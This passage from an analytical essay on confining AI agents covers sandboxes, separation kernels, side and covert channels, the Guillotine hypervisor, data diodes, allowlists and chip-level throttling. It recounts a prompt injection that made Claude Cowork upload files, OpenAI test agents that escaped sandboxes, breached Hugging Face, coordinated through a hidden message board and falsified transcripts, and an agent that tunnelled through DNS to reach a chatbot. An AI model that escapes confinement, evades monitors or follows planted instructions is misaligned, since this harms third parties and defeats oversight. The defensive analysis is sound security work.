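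The third product, Claude Cowork, is for office workers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge commands. It uses a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The virtual machine can access a settings folder and the folder the user selects, while the user's passwords and keys stay outside it. Users can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working even if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine.

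At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product was useless, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and left code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still controls what the code can reach.

This seems right for the code, but Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. These servers connect the agent to things like databases, and Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install. In McCann's terms, the boundary of the agent's capabilities is therefore wider than the boundary the virtual machine enforces, and administrators have to cover the difference by deciding which tools to allow.

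Confinement can also make an agent harder to monitor when the barrier blocks the view from outside. Many companies install security software on employees' computers to detect intrusions, and the Cowork virtual machine appears to that software as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and the kernel's filters have all been dependable, but that a program it wrote itself to control outgoing traffic failed. The older components had been attacked for years, so their developers had time to find and fix flaws. Still, a good record in ordinary use is weak evidence that these components would contain a capable model making a sustained effort to get out.

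### Rushby's separation kernel

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) gives a precise form to the idea of making one computer behave like several isolated ones. Security kernels at that time were meant to enforce one policy over a whole system, but designers kept having to make exceptions for practical reasons. For example, a program that manages a shared printer has to read files at every level of secrecy and delete them after printing. Under the usual military rules, a program cleared to read top-secret files couldn't delete less secret ones. Designers therefore allowed the printing program to break the rules, but then they had to verify it too, without an agreed standard for what to prove about it.

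Rushby proposed instead to begin by imagining physically separate machines. Each user has a private computer with a single line to a shared file server. Because users can exchange files only through the server, their computers can run anything, and only the server needs to be trustworthy. In the complaints example, the agent would have one machine, the customer database another, and the gateway to the outside a third. If there is no line from the agent's machine to the gateway, nobody needs to establish what the agent intends.

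Separate machines were often too expensive, so Rushby proposed a separation kernel that would imitate them on one processor. The kernel's only task is to give each component an environment that the component can't distinguish from its own machine, and to allow only the communication lines specified in the design. Unlike Anderson's reference monitor, it has no list of who may read which file. The file server and other specialised components make those decisions. This makes the kernel simpler and lets engineers verify the separation without first deciding what the policy should be.

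He also described how to prove that such a kernel works. Suppose that two components, red and black, share a processor, and that an operation on behalf of red changes the machine's state from s to t. Let R(s) be the state of red's imaginary private machine when the real machine is in state s, and let B(s) be the same for black. The proof must establish two things about every such operation:

- R(t) is the state that red's private machine would have reached from R(s) on its own.
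- B(t) = B(s), so that nothing has changed from black's point of view.

Four more conditions deal with devices and the choice of the next operation. One is that a device belonging to black can't change R.

These conditions describe complete isolation, but useful components have to communicate. Rushby's solution was to remove the permitted channels for the purposes of the proof. If red and black communicate through a shared object X, the verifier replaces X with two unconnected objects, one for each side, and then tries to prove complete isolation. If the proof succeeds, X was the only channel between red and black.

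A working example, the Secure User Environment, ran on a small computer from the 1970s and occupied about 5,000 words of memory. Strict limits kept it simple. Each component had a fixed block of memory and ran until it released the processor itself. The designers also banned direct memory access, in which a device reads and writes memory without going through the processor, because it bypasses the hardware that keeps components apart. That ban would hardly be practical on an AI server, whose GPUs and network cards depend on direct memory access for their speed.

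### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known proof about a modern kernel covers seL4, a small kernel with about 10,000 lines of verified code. The first proof, from 2009, showed that the C code does exactly what its specification describes. Later proofs showed that, in certain configurations, the kernel stops one application from changing another's data, interfering with its access to resources or learning its secrets without permission. Some configurations also have a proof that the machine code matches the C code, so their users don't have to trust the compiler.

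The project reports no functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. During that time, developers found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, including those for several processor cores and for Intel's virtualisation hardware. They also found small defects in every kind of code that the proof leaves out. This contrast is better evidence for verification than the clean record alone, because similar programmers wrote both kinds of code and people used both.

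seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is unusually explicit about what the proof takes for granted. It assumes that the hardware works as its documentation describes, and that some 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors are correct, along with about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Devices with direct memory access must be absent or well behaved, which in practice means that somebody has to verify their drivers. The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in its model of the hardware, and that model leaves out timing.

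Several of these assumptions are hard to meet on a server that runs a large model, because it has many processor cores and uses GPUs with direct memory access. GPU drivers are also among the complicated programs that worried Babcock and colleagues. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a multicore proof and protection against timing channels as work in progress. The seL4 proof also depends on a sensible configuration, because a correct kernel enforces whatever permissions an administrator has set.

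### Leaks through a shared processor

Timing matters because programs can affect each other without exchanging data. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory much faster than main memory. When two programs share a cache, each can push the other's data out, so one program can learn something about the other's activity from how long its own memory requests take. Processors also contain predictors, which guess a program's next step from past behaviour so that the processor can start work early. Those guesses can depend on a neighbouring program's history, and the early work can leave traces in the cache even when the guess was wrong. Such leaks are called side channels, or covert channels when one program deliberately uses them to send information to another.

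A side channel reveals information and doesn't in itself give an attacker control. But the information may include a password, an encryption key, or details of the hypervisor that help with a later attack.

Most of the isolation methods on the ladder offer little protection against side channels. gVisor intercepts system calls, which a side channel doesn't need, so it relies on the host and the hardware for defence. Agache and colleagues write that no single layer can stop all of these attacks. Amazon turns off the feature that lets two programs run on one processor core at the same time, prevents guests from sharing identical pages of memory, and enables several kernel protections. Firecracker leaves other parts of the system to handle leaks through power use and temperature. Each measure protects against known attacks, and some reduce performance. Guillotine starts by giving the confined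 program its own processor, which removes the shared caches and predictors altogether.

### Guillotine's separate processors

Mickens and colleagues assume that the attacker is the model itself, after training, while it answers requests and uses outside services, and that it may be actively malicious. They want to stop it from escaping, from studying its sandbox to learn how to escape, and from improving itself without limit. They trust the hypervisor, the special chips it runs on, the physical safeguards and the misbehaviour detector. They trust the human administrators only partly, so important decisions require several votes. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, saw the design as a way to give AI safety policies the technical enforcement many of them lack.

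A conventional hypervisor and its guests take turns on the same processor cores. Guillotine has model cores, which run only the model's code once the system has started, and hypervisor cores, which run only the hypervisor. Each kind has its own main memory and caches. There is no wiring from a model core to the hypervisor's memory, so Guillotine doesn't need the tables that a conventional hypervisor uses to keep guests out of its memory.

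A hypervisor core is wired so that it can pause a model core, read or change its contents, run it one instruction at a time or power it down. It can also read and write the memory of a paused model core and prevent the model from creating new executable code. A model core has no instructions for doing any of this to a hypervisor core. This one-way access addresses the problem that Anthropic's customers had with Cowork, because the hypervisor can still inspect the model despite the barrier that confines it.

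A hypervisor core can also clear a model core's caches and predictors. Mickens and colleagues want this even when no other program uses that core, because the model might hide information in them and retrieve it later, acting as both the sender and the receiver of a covert channel.

The separation makes the hypervisor simpler as well as safer. The hypervisor doesn't have to divide processor time among guests or simulate devices on the model's cores, and the chips don't need a special mode for virtual machines. Mickens and colleagues want a formal proof that the hypervisor is correct, and cite seL4 as evidence that this is feasible. seL4 had defects in its unverified code for supporting conventional virtualisation hardware. Guillotine would avoid that problem because it doesn't use such hardware, but the proof would still have to cover new chips as well as software.

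The model can use devices only through ports, each of which grants access to one device. To make a request, the model core writes it into memory shared with the hypervisor cores, then signals one of them. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is "reasonable", operates the device and writes the result to the same memory. A hardware filter limits the rate of signals so that the model can't overwhelm the hypervisor. Ordinary servers sometimes let a guest control a device directly for speed. Guillotine forbids this so that the hypervisor can inspect and record every exchange.

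The separation is incomplete because the hypervisor has to read requests written by a possibly malicious model, so the code that reads them is part of the attack surface. The model could also measure how long replies take and perhaps infer something about the hypervisor's work. Mickens and colleagues claim to eliminate "many kinds" of side channel rather than all of them, which is defensible. Hiding the hypervisor's design is a weaker part of the plan, because the general design is public and may have been in a model's training data. Protecting secrets that change, such as encryption keys, is more valuable.

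GPUs are harder to fit into the scheme. The design treats them as devices behind ports, so the hypervisor can check what the model core sends to a GPU and what comes back. The hypervisor can also pause, step through and clear the model's processor cores, but most of the computation for inference runs on GPUs. The paper doesn't explain in similar detail how a hypervisor core would inspect a computation inside a GPU or clear what the model left there.

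It is also difficult to decide when to use these powers. Mickens and colleagues treat the misbehaviour detector as a black box that receives observations from the hypervisor and returns a verdict. The system can then move the model to a stricter isolation level or restrict its ports. They discuss filters on prompts and answers, and also sketch a detector that would watch for dangerous patterns in the model's internal computation and alter or stop that computation. All of these are semantic guardrails and can miss things for the same reasons as any other. The paper argues that methods for interpreting models are fragile, which is also a reason to doubt detectors that read a model's internal state.

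The model's processors have no wiring to the hypervisor's memory, so Guillotine doesn't need the detector to keep the model out of it. But deciding whether a request through an open port is harmful takes some judgement. If the complaints agent has a port to the network, separating the processors doesn't show whether an outgoing file is being stolen. "Reasonable" could simply mean that a request has the right format and an approved destination, but that check would let through harmful requests that meet both conditions. The hardware adds a detector that the model can't disable and that monitors every exchange through a port. This is an improvement over a guardrail inside the model's own weights, even if the detector's verdicts are no more accurate.

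Mickens and colleagues presented Guillotine at a 2025 workshop as a design, without a prototype or measurements, so its resistance to attack and its speed are both unknown. Speed may matter as much as security. Inference can involve a great many exchanges with a GPU, and each would have to pass through a hypervisor core, which could slow the model. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would raise the cost of running a model, and suggest that laws could require it for dangerous models and reduce the legal liability of companies that use it. Such laws might be enough to get it adopted if the delay is small, but if the delay is large, developers in a race have the same reason to refuse Guillotine as to refuse heavy containment.

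## Controlling what crosses the boundary

A confined program still has to receive work and deliver results, so any useful confinement leaves some links open. In Guillotine these links are ports, and in Rushby's design they are lines connecting separate machines to a file server. The designer has to limit what can pass along these links, in which direction and how fast.

### Lampson's confinement problem

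In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked how a customer could let somebody else's program work on private data without the program passing that data to its author. In the complaints example, the company is the customer and the agent is the program. Lampson pointed out that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong results, while a leak usually leaves none. Anthropic similarly observes that once planted instructions have led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

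Lampson sorted leaks by the kind of channel they use.

- **Storage channels** use something that the system stores. The program might write the data to a file that its author can open later. Even a program that can only read files may have such a channel, if another program can tell which files are currently open.
- **Legitimate channels** are the program's proper outputs. Lampson's example is the bill for using the program. The author gets a copy, and the amount could encode a few bits of the customer's data.
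- **Covert channels** use something that has nothing to do with communication. If the program alternates between heavy and light use of the machine, another program can read the pattern from its own changes in speed. Leaks through a shared processor cache work in a similar way.

Many later writers count storage channels as covert too.

Total isolation would stop all of these leaks, but the confined program could never call any other program, including the operating system. Lampson rejected this as impractical. He instead proposed a rule he called transitivity: if a confined program calls a program that the customer doesn't trust, the customer must confine that program too. He also required the confined program to keep nothing from one use to the next. Many AI agents break this condition because they keep notes between sessions.

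For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed masking, in which the customer decides in advance everything the program puts into the channel. The customer calculates the bill from a published price list, so the program cannot influence the amount. To mask the machine's speed, the operating system has to slow the program down or add pointless disk activity until the pattern matches what the customer specified.

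All this depends on having a complete list of the channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* says that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing bugs doesn't remove it. For example, a disk that is working correctly still responds more slowly when it is busy. A designer could give every program a fixed share of the disk, whether the program needs it or not, but that wastes much of the disk's capacity. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding aim of limiting how much information a covert channel could carry.

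Noise can lower the limit, but it almost never closes the channel. Lampson noted that suitable coding gets a message through however small the program's effect on the system is, as long as the effect isn't zero. Information theory gives the rate. Suppose the program sends signals that each stand for 0 or 1, and the receiver misreads each one with probability p. Each signal can then carry at most

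C = 1 + p·log₂p + (1−p)·log₂(1−p) bits.

With no errors, the capacity C is 1 bit per signal. If the receiver misreads 40% of the signals, C falls to about 0.029. At ten signals a second, the channel carries 0.29 bits a second and can leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 15 minutes. If the defender adds enough noise to raise the error rate to 49%, leaking the same key takes about a day. Capacity reaches zero only at a 50% error rate, where the receiver can do no better than guess.

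### What a rate limit protects

The time a leak takes is its size divided by the channel's rate. A terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, is a realistic size for a large model, since Llama 3.1's 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

| What leaks | Size in bits | Time at 1 megabit a second | Time at 1 bit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | under a millisecond | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
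| Page of text (2,000 characters) | 16,000 | 0.016 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| Customer file (10 megabytes) | 80 million | 80 seconds | 2.5 years |
| Model weights (1 terabyte) | 8 trillion | 93 days | about 250,000 years |

Rate limits therefore protect large secrets but not small ones. A limit of 1 megabit a second would give a company about three months to notice that somebody was stealing its model, but it wouldn't protect the customer file. A limit of 1 bit a second would keep the customer file fairly safe too, but still not the key.

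A company can protect a key by changing it often. If a key leaks at 1 bit a second and changes every minute, it is out of date before a quarter of it has leaked. This doesn't work for a customer's name, a password that somebody uses elsewhere, or a short, dangerous answer, because these keep their value after they leak.

Rates also add up across channels. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and chooses each from a vocabulary of about 131,000. Each token can then carry at most 17 bits, so one conversation can carry at most 850 bits a second. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take about 300 years, but a thousand simultaneous conversations could send it in 109 days. This is a worst case, because the model would need access to its own weights as data, an accomplice would have to collect the answers, and text that used all 17 bits per token would look like gibberish. Still, a service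 with more customers must let out more data, so a cap on total traffic protects the weights less.

### Air gaps and data diodes

An air gap reduces the rate of data transfer over the network to zero, so no network attack can cross it directly. Armed forces use air gaps for some networks that carry secret material, and some power stations and factories use them for the computers that control machinery. Researchers have shown that infected computers can still signal to nearby devices with sound, heat or stray radio waves, but these channels are usually slow and need a receiver within range that is set up to detect the signal.

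Air-gapped machines still need updates, and their users still need results, so people carry files across on USB sticks or discs. In a careful transfer, an operator outside copies the file to a blank disc. A separate computer scans the disc for known malicious code and may convert the file to a simpler format in which such code is harder to hide. An authorised person then takes the disc inside, and afterwards it stays there or is shredded.

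If the disc or stick leaves again, it can carry data out quickly. Taking a full one-terabyte drive on a ten-minute walk moves an average of about 13 gigabits a second. Removable media can also bring attacks in. Investigators generally think that Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, reached the isolated control computers of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant on a USB stick.

A data diode is a permanent connection that carries data in only one direction. The usual design has a light source on the sending side, a light detector on the receiving side and a single optical fibre between them. The receiving side has no light source and the sending side has no detector, so even an attacker who controls every program on both computers can't send a message backwards.

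The diode's direction depends on what the owner wants to protect. A secret military network can have a diode pointing inwards, so analysts can receive news and maps from less secret networks but nothing secret can leave by that link. A power station can have one pointing outwards, so head office can see a turbine's temperature but no command from the office network can reach the turbine's controls.

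A data diode passes data in only one direction, so the receiver cannot tell the sender which pieces of a file arrived. In an ordinary file transfer, the receiver acknowledges each piece and the sender repeats any that go missing. Across a diode, a program on the sending side has to number the pieces and send extra copies or error-correcting data, and a program on the receiving side puts the file back together. Suppose a company sends a terabyte of weights into a confined site in pieces of 1,500 bytes, and one piece in a million is lost at random. If it sends one copy, about 670 of the 667 million pieces go missing. If it sends two, a piece is lost only when both copies are, and the chance that the file is incomplete falls to about 1 in 1,500. Losses in practice tend to come in bursts, so the sender would space the copies apart.

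For the same reason, nobody can log in to a remote computer, search a database or talk to a chatbot through one diode. An inward diode would be a good way to deliver software or training data to a confined model, and an outward one could copy the model's activity logs to a machine the model couldn't otherwise reach. A complaints desk needs both directions. Its designers could fit one diode each way and put a checking computer on the outward path, so that every reply has to pass through it. But this would recreate a two-way channel, and its security would again depend on how well the computer checks the replies. A diode controls only the direction of data, so an outward one carries a stolen customer file as readily as a turbine temperature, and an inward one carries a malicious update.

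### What an allowlist lets through

Most companies want their agents to use at least part of the internet, so they usually limit outbound connections to an allowlist of destinations. When a confined program tries to connect to a named site, a lookup service first turns the name into a numerical address. The connection then goes to a gateway, which blocks it if the destination isn't on the list. The gateway has to be the only way out, because a program could use any other route to avoid the check. Anderson wanted his reference monitor always invoked for the same reason.

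An allowlist restricts where data may go but does little to restrict what happens there. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork. The product must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the allowlist. Those servers also accept file uploads to any customer's account. An attacker prepared a file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own account. When a user put that file in the folder shared with Claude, Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The gateway allowed the upload because the address was approved.

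Every part worked as its designers had specified, which makes this a harder problem than a bug. Anthropic concluded that it should think of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because approving an address gives the agent every function available there, including functions nobody considered when writing the list. This is another example of the gap between McCann's two boundaries, except that here the tool outside the rules was available through an address the rules allowed.

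Anthropic fixed this by checking whose account a request used as well as where it was going. A proxy, a program that relays traffic and can inspect it, now intercepts requests to Anthropic's servers and passes only those carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine, so the attacker's key no longer works. The proxy sits inside the virtual machine because the servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The drawback of this placement is that an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

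The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere for the agent. If an approved server will do this, the agent can indirectly reach whatever that server can reach, including many servers that aren't on the allowlist. Security engineers call a server that an attacker misuses this way a confused deputy. In the summer of 2026, a confused deputy caused a far more serious failure at OpenAI.

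### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet, its internal systems, and each other.

The test relied heavily on confinement because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the guardrails. It ran the test without the classifiers that block hacking in its public products, because they would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the test also ran without the usual system prompts, the model that reviews risky actions, or the monitors that read models' reasoning.

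The weak point was a link OpenAI had allowed on purpose. Agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service, JFrog's Artifactory. Unlike the agents, the service could reach the internet to download packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and got it to forward other requests. They also used its storage to leave messages for each other.

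From there, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for material about the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was unaffected.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and could examine more than a thousand complete transcripts. Their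 counts are probably good approximations, but they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out the hidden strings by other means, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

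OpenAI had several chances to intervene, which its technical report sets out in detail.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service, and around this time an internal team notices both that and the message board | No effective action |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the research network | On-call staff trace the activity to the test and let it continue |
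| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic crashes the package service, and staff find that agents have administrator's rights on it | It blocks the known flaws, rebuilds the service and restarts the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 19–20 July | A security tool detects agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | It stops the tests and connects the agents to the Hugging Face attack |

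The final alert came eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks from the first internet access in May to understand what was going on. Part of the problem was that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance, although other staff had seen it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an account of missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have prompted an earlier response.

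When OpenAI repaired the package service in early July, it blocked the flaws it knew about but left the service connected to both the agents and the internet. Agents found another way through within two days of the rebuilt service coming online. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, calls the repair a band-aid and complains that OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. OpenAI's report confirms that on 19 July agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to break out of the service's container and take over the machine it ran on.

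The design broke Lampson's transitivity rule. The confined agents called a package service that could reach the internet, so that service had to be either trustworthy enough to resist them or confined too. The design also broke his ban on memory. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but the service stored whatever one agent wrote and made it available to the next, which created a storage channel between them. Wijk and colleagues note that the software was never designed to keep its users apart.

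The direct controls did better. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an attempt to reach the internet by an agent that had taken full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent got out only through the package service. An inward data diode would probably have closed that route. OpenAI could have sent approved packages through the diode to a local store, and no request from the store could have travelled back. Agents would have had only the packages that someone had thought to include. The diode wouldn't have prevented the message board, though, because the board was on the agents' side of the boundary. Preventing it would have required giving each agent its own read-only copy of the store.

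Outward diodes for logs would also have had a limited effect, because a diode can stop an agent from altering a record after it has left but not from supplying a false one. Agents found ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran, and Wijk and colleagues found some small-scale falsification of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the records that its scoring programs and monitors read.

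The incident counts against the strong thesis, since a company relied on confinement with its guardrails reduced and the confinement failed. But the confinement was ordinary software with a known link to the internet, so its failure is weak evidence about stricter designs. The missing guardrails might have helped. OpenAI's later tests suggest that the instructions and harness from its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These figures probably overstate the guardrails' benefit somewhat, because they come from preliminary or retrospective tests and OpenAI had used its knowledge of this incident to improve its monitoring. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers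 draw the related conclusion that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### What OpenAI changed, and the DNS episode

OpenAI first cut off all outbound access from its research sandboxes and removed the package service from them. It then began rebuilding the environment on the assumption that an agent may take over any single part of it. Risky code now has to run in virtual machines. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster of computers have independent network controls, so a flaw in one set shouldn't be enough to let an agent out. OpenAI has also barred high-risk work from both direct internet access and "transitive" access through another service. Lampson also applied the idea of transitivity to confinement. Some high-risk work can still use a stored copy of web pages.

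OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. It now requires monitors that read a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff should pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI has thus tightened both confinement and semantic guardrails, as the weak thesis would recommend.

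On 20 September an agent got past the new controls. OpenAI was training it to find information, supposedly using only an offline copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's explanation. When the agent's searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot directly, but the web proxy blocked it. The agent then found that the environment's Domain Name System (DNS) lookup service could reach the public internet. It used this service to exchange messages with the chatbot and, after a successful trial, sent 18 more questions.

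In Lampson's terms this was close to a covert channel, since a lookup service is meant to find addresses, not carry conversations. It also shows the limits of slowing a channel down, because an agent doesn't need a fast connection to ask a chatbot for help. A 200-character question takes up 1,600 bits, so even at 1 bit a second it would get out in less than half an hour.

OpenAI described the episode as "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, and the reported consequences were small. The episode matters because the safety case, the written argument for why the training was safe to run, rested on two assumptions: that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, even though OpenAI had spent the previous two months hardening this part of its systems. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent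 layers and says either would have stopped the agent. It also restricts lookups to a short list of sites and request types. Limiting the request types matters for the same reason as Anthropic's fix to its allowlist.

OpenAI detected the breach much faster than in July but took hours to stop the run. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether it was supposed to stop, and they ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In that time, a channel of 1 bit a second can carry 35 encryption keys. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and carried out further attacks on the system itself. It decided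 not to resume training that model.

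## Limits and proofs built into chips

Halting a large run on a false alarm is expensive. Staff who are unsure whether to stop one, as OpenAI's were in September, could use a milder response, for example a chip that runs the model at a fraction of its normal speed while somebody investigates. Chips can also provide signed evidence of which software they started with, so that a remote customer or regulator can check whether the promised confinement is there.

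### Slowing a model inside the chip

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, by Haiyue Ma and others at Princeton University, describes a chip of the first kind. In its threat model, the attacker may be a model working as an agent, a malicious person, or both. The model may run any code on the host, interact directly with the operating system and rewrite the low-level programs that perform its own calculations. The person may have physical possession of the chip. The threat model assumes that neither can alter the chip's circuits, which is a safer assumption for the model than for a person with a laboratory. No software can address the throttling circuits, so a model that noticed the slowdown could not reverse it.

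The throttle restricts traffic in the chip's memory. A GPU spends much of its time moving numbers between a large main memory and its processor cores, through a cache called L2 that serves all the cores. Each core also has its own small, fast memory, called shared memory because the many threads running on that core share it. Ma and colleagues compared ten ways to restrict this traffic and designed circuits for four.

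- **L2 size.** A mask stops new data from entering part of the cache.
- **L2 latency.** A buffer holds each request to the cache for extra clock cycles.
- **L2 bandwidth.** A counter lets the cache send at most one response every few cycles.
- **Shared-memory access rate.** An arbiter makes sections of a core's memory take turns, so fewer of them respond in the same cycle.

These controls affect a language model's two phases differently. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, handling thousands of tokens together, and the cores repeatedly reuse data from the L2 cache. If the cache shrinks, they have to fetch that data again from main memory. Extra latency hardly matters, because the cores have other calculations to do while they wait.

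In the second phase, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. The chip uses each number it fetches in far fewer calculations than in the first phase, so a smaller cache makes almost no difference. But the cores soon run out of other work and have to wait for each delayed request.

The losses below are for an eighth of the normal resource, or eight times the normal latency.

| Control | Speed lost processing a prompt | Speed lost generating tokens | Added flip-flops |
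|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 latency | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access rate | 63% | 17% | 0 |

The paper's summary figure is under about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) per control. Two of the four controls need slightly more, but even 10,680 flip-flops are a negligible addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

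The circuits switch within one cycle, but the workload takes longer to settle at its new speed. During prompt processing, it settled in about 5,000 cycles with the shared-memory control. With the L2 size control it took about 80,000, because data already in the masked part of the cache stays usable until the program moves on to other data. At the chip's clock of 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds. (The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a slip.) There is no equivalent figure for token generation, because the team's measure of progress doesn't capture the slowdown properly there.

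All of these results come from simulating an Nvidia A100, not from a built chip. The team simulated the main calculations of three open models and added up the times to estimate a full run. They expect the trends to hold on newer GPUs but haven't tested this. They also ran six programs from fields such as graphics and scientific computing. Most of these slowed much less than the language model. Switching off processor cores, the more obvious way to throttle a chip, slowed nearly everything.

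### What an 80% cut achieves

A chip that loses 80% of its speed takes five hours to do what it used to do in one. Five throttled chips do as much per hour as one at full speed, so anyone with spare chips can restore the original throughput if the work can be split. A company that answers thousands of separate customers can split its work easily.

An agent that has to see the result of one step before choosing the next can't make up for throttling by splitting those steps across more chips. If chips are throttled to a fifth of their speed and a share s of an hour's work can't be split, n chips finish it in 5(s + (1−s)/n) hours. With s at 20%, five throttled chips take 1.8 hours, and no number of them can finish in less than the original hour. Throttling is also more effective if it reaches every chip the attacker could use. A cluster of 1,000 chips throttled this way does the work of 200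 at full speed.

An 80% performance loss also requires the right control for each phase. Suppose a task spends half an hour processing prompts and half an hour generating tokens. Cutting the L2 size alone stretches the task to about three hours, because token generation barely slows. The latency control works well when the chip handles few tokens at once, but the other three become more effective somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens. An operator could therefore reduce the slowdown from the latency control by grouping more conversations together, unless the chip also applied the other controls.

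A model might also rewrite its own software to need less of the throttled resource. Ma and colleagues argue that it would gain little, because the programs they simulated already adapt to the hardware. This is plausible, but they didn't have a model or a programmer try such a rewrite.

### Whether speed is a good measure of danger

The case for throttling assumes that danger rises with capability, and that capability is proportional to both the quality of a system's output and its speed. On that assumption, a throttled system must either take longer, which gives defenders time, or switch to a weaker, less dangerous model. The Princeton team measured the slowdown carefully but did not test its assumed connection to danger.

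The connection is most convincing when an attack takes a long time and somebody has already noticed it. Staff took two and a half hours to end the September run of OpenAI's agent. At a fifth of its speed, the agent would have done about half an hour's work in that time. Even that slowdown might not have changed much, since the agent sent the chatbot so few questions.

For harms that need little computation, a chip's speed is almost useless as a measure of risk. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes a 500-token answer in 10 seconds. After an 80% cut in speed, it takes 50 seconds. If the answer is a recipe for a poison, the extra 40 seconds don't protect anyone. An agent can delete a database with one command. Translating a library takes vastly more computation than either and is harmless. Slowing the chip also can't force a switch to a weaker model, because an agent with no deadline can wait.

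The chip also needs a way to determine when to throttle. Ma and colleagues leave detection to other researchers but sketch two arrangements. A classifier on the chip could monitor the model, which would keep the whole process in hardware but depends on progress in interpreting models. Or a trusted authority could send the chip a signed command. The signature prevents forgery, but an attacker could block the command and keep the chip running at full speed. A designer could instead make the chip slow down unless it keeps receiving permission, but then network failures would slow it down for honest users too.

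As with Guillotine, the throttle will miss whatever its detector misses. But false alarms should do less damage, so operators can use a more sensitive detector. This advantage is small at the deepest setting, an 80% cut, where an honest user loses eight minutes of work in a ten-minute false alarm, compared with ten under a complete pause. With a 50% cut, the user loses five minutes, and any throttle at least lets other programs on the chip keep running.

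### How a chip proves what it is running

A limit built into a chip has no effect if the model runs on a different chip, and software on a remote machine can report a false identity. Measured boot and attestation are meant to solve this problem.

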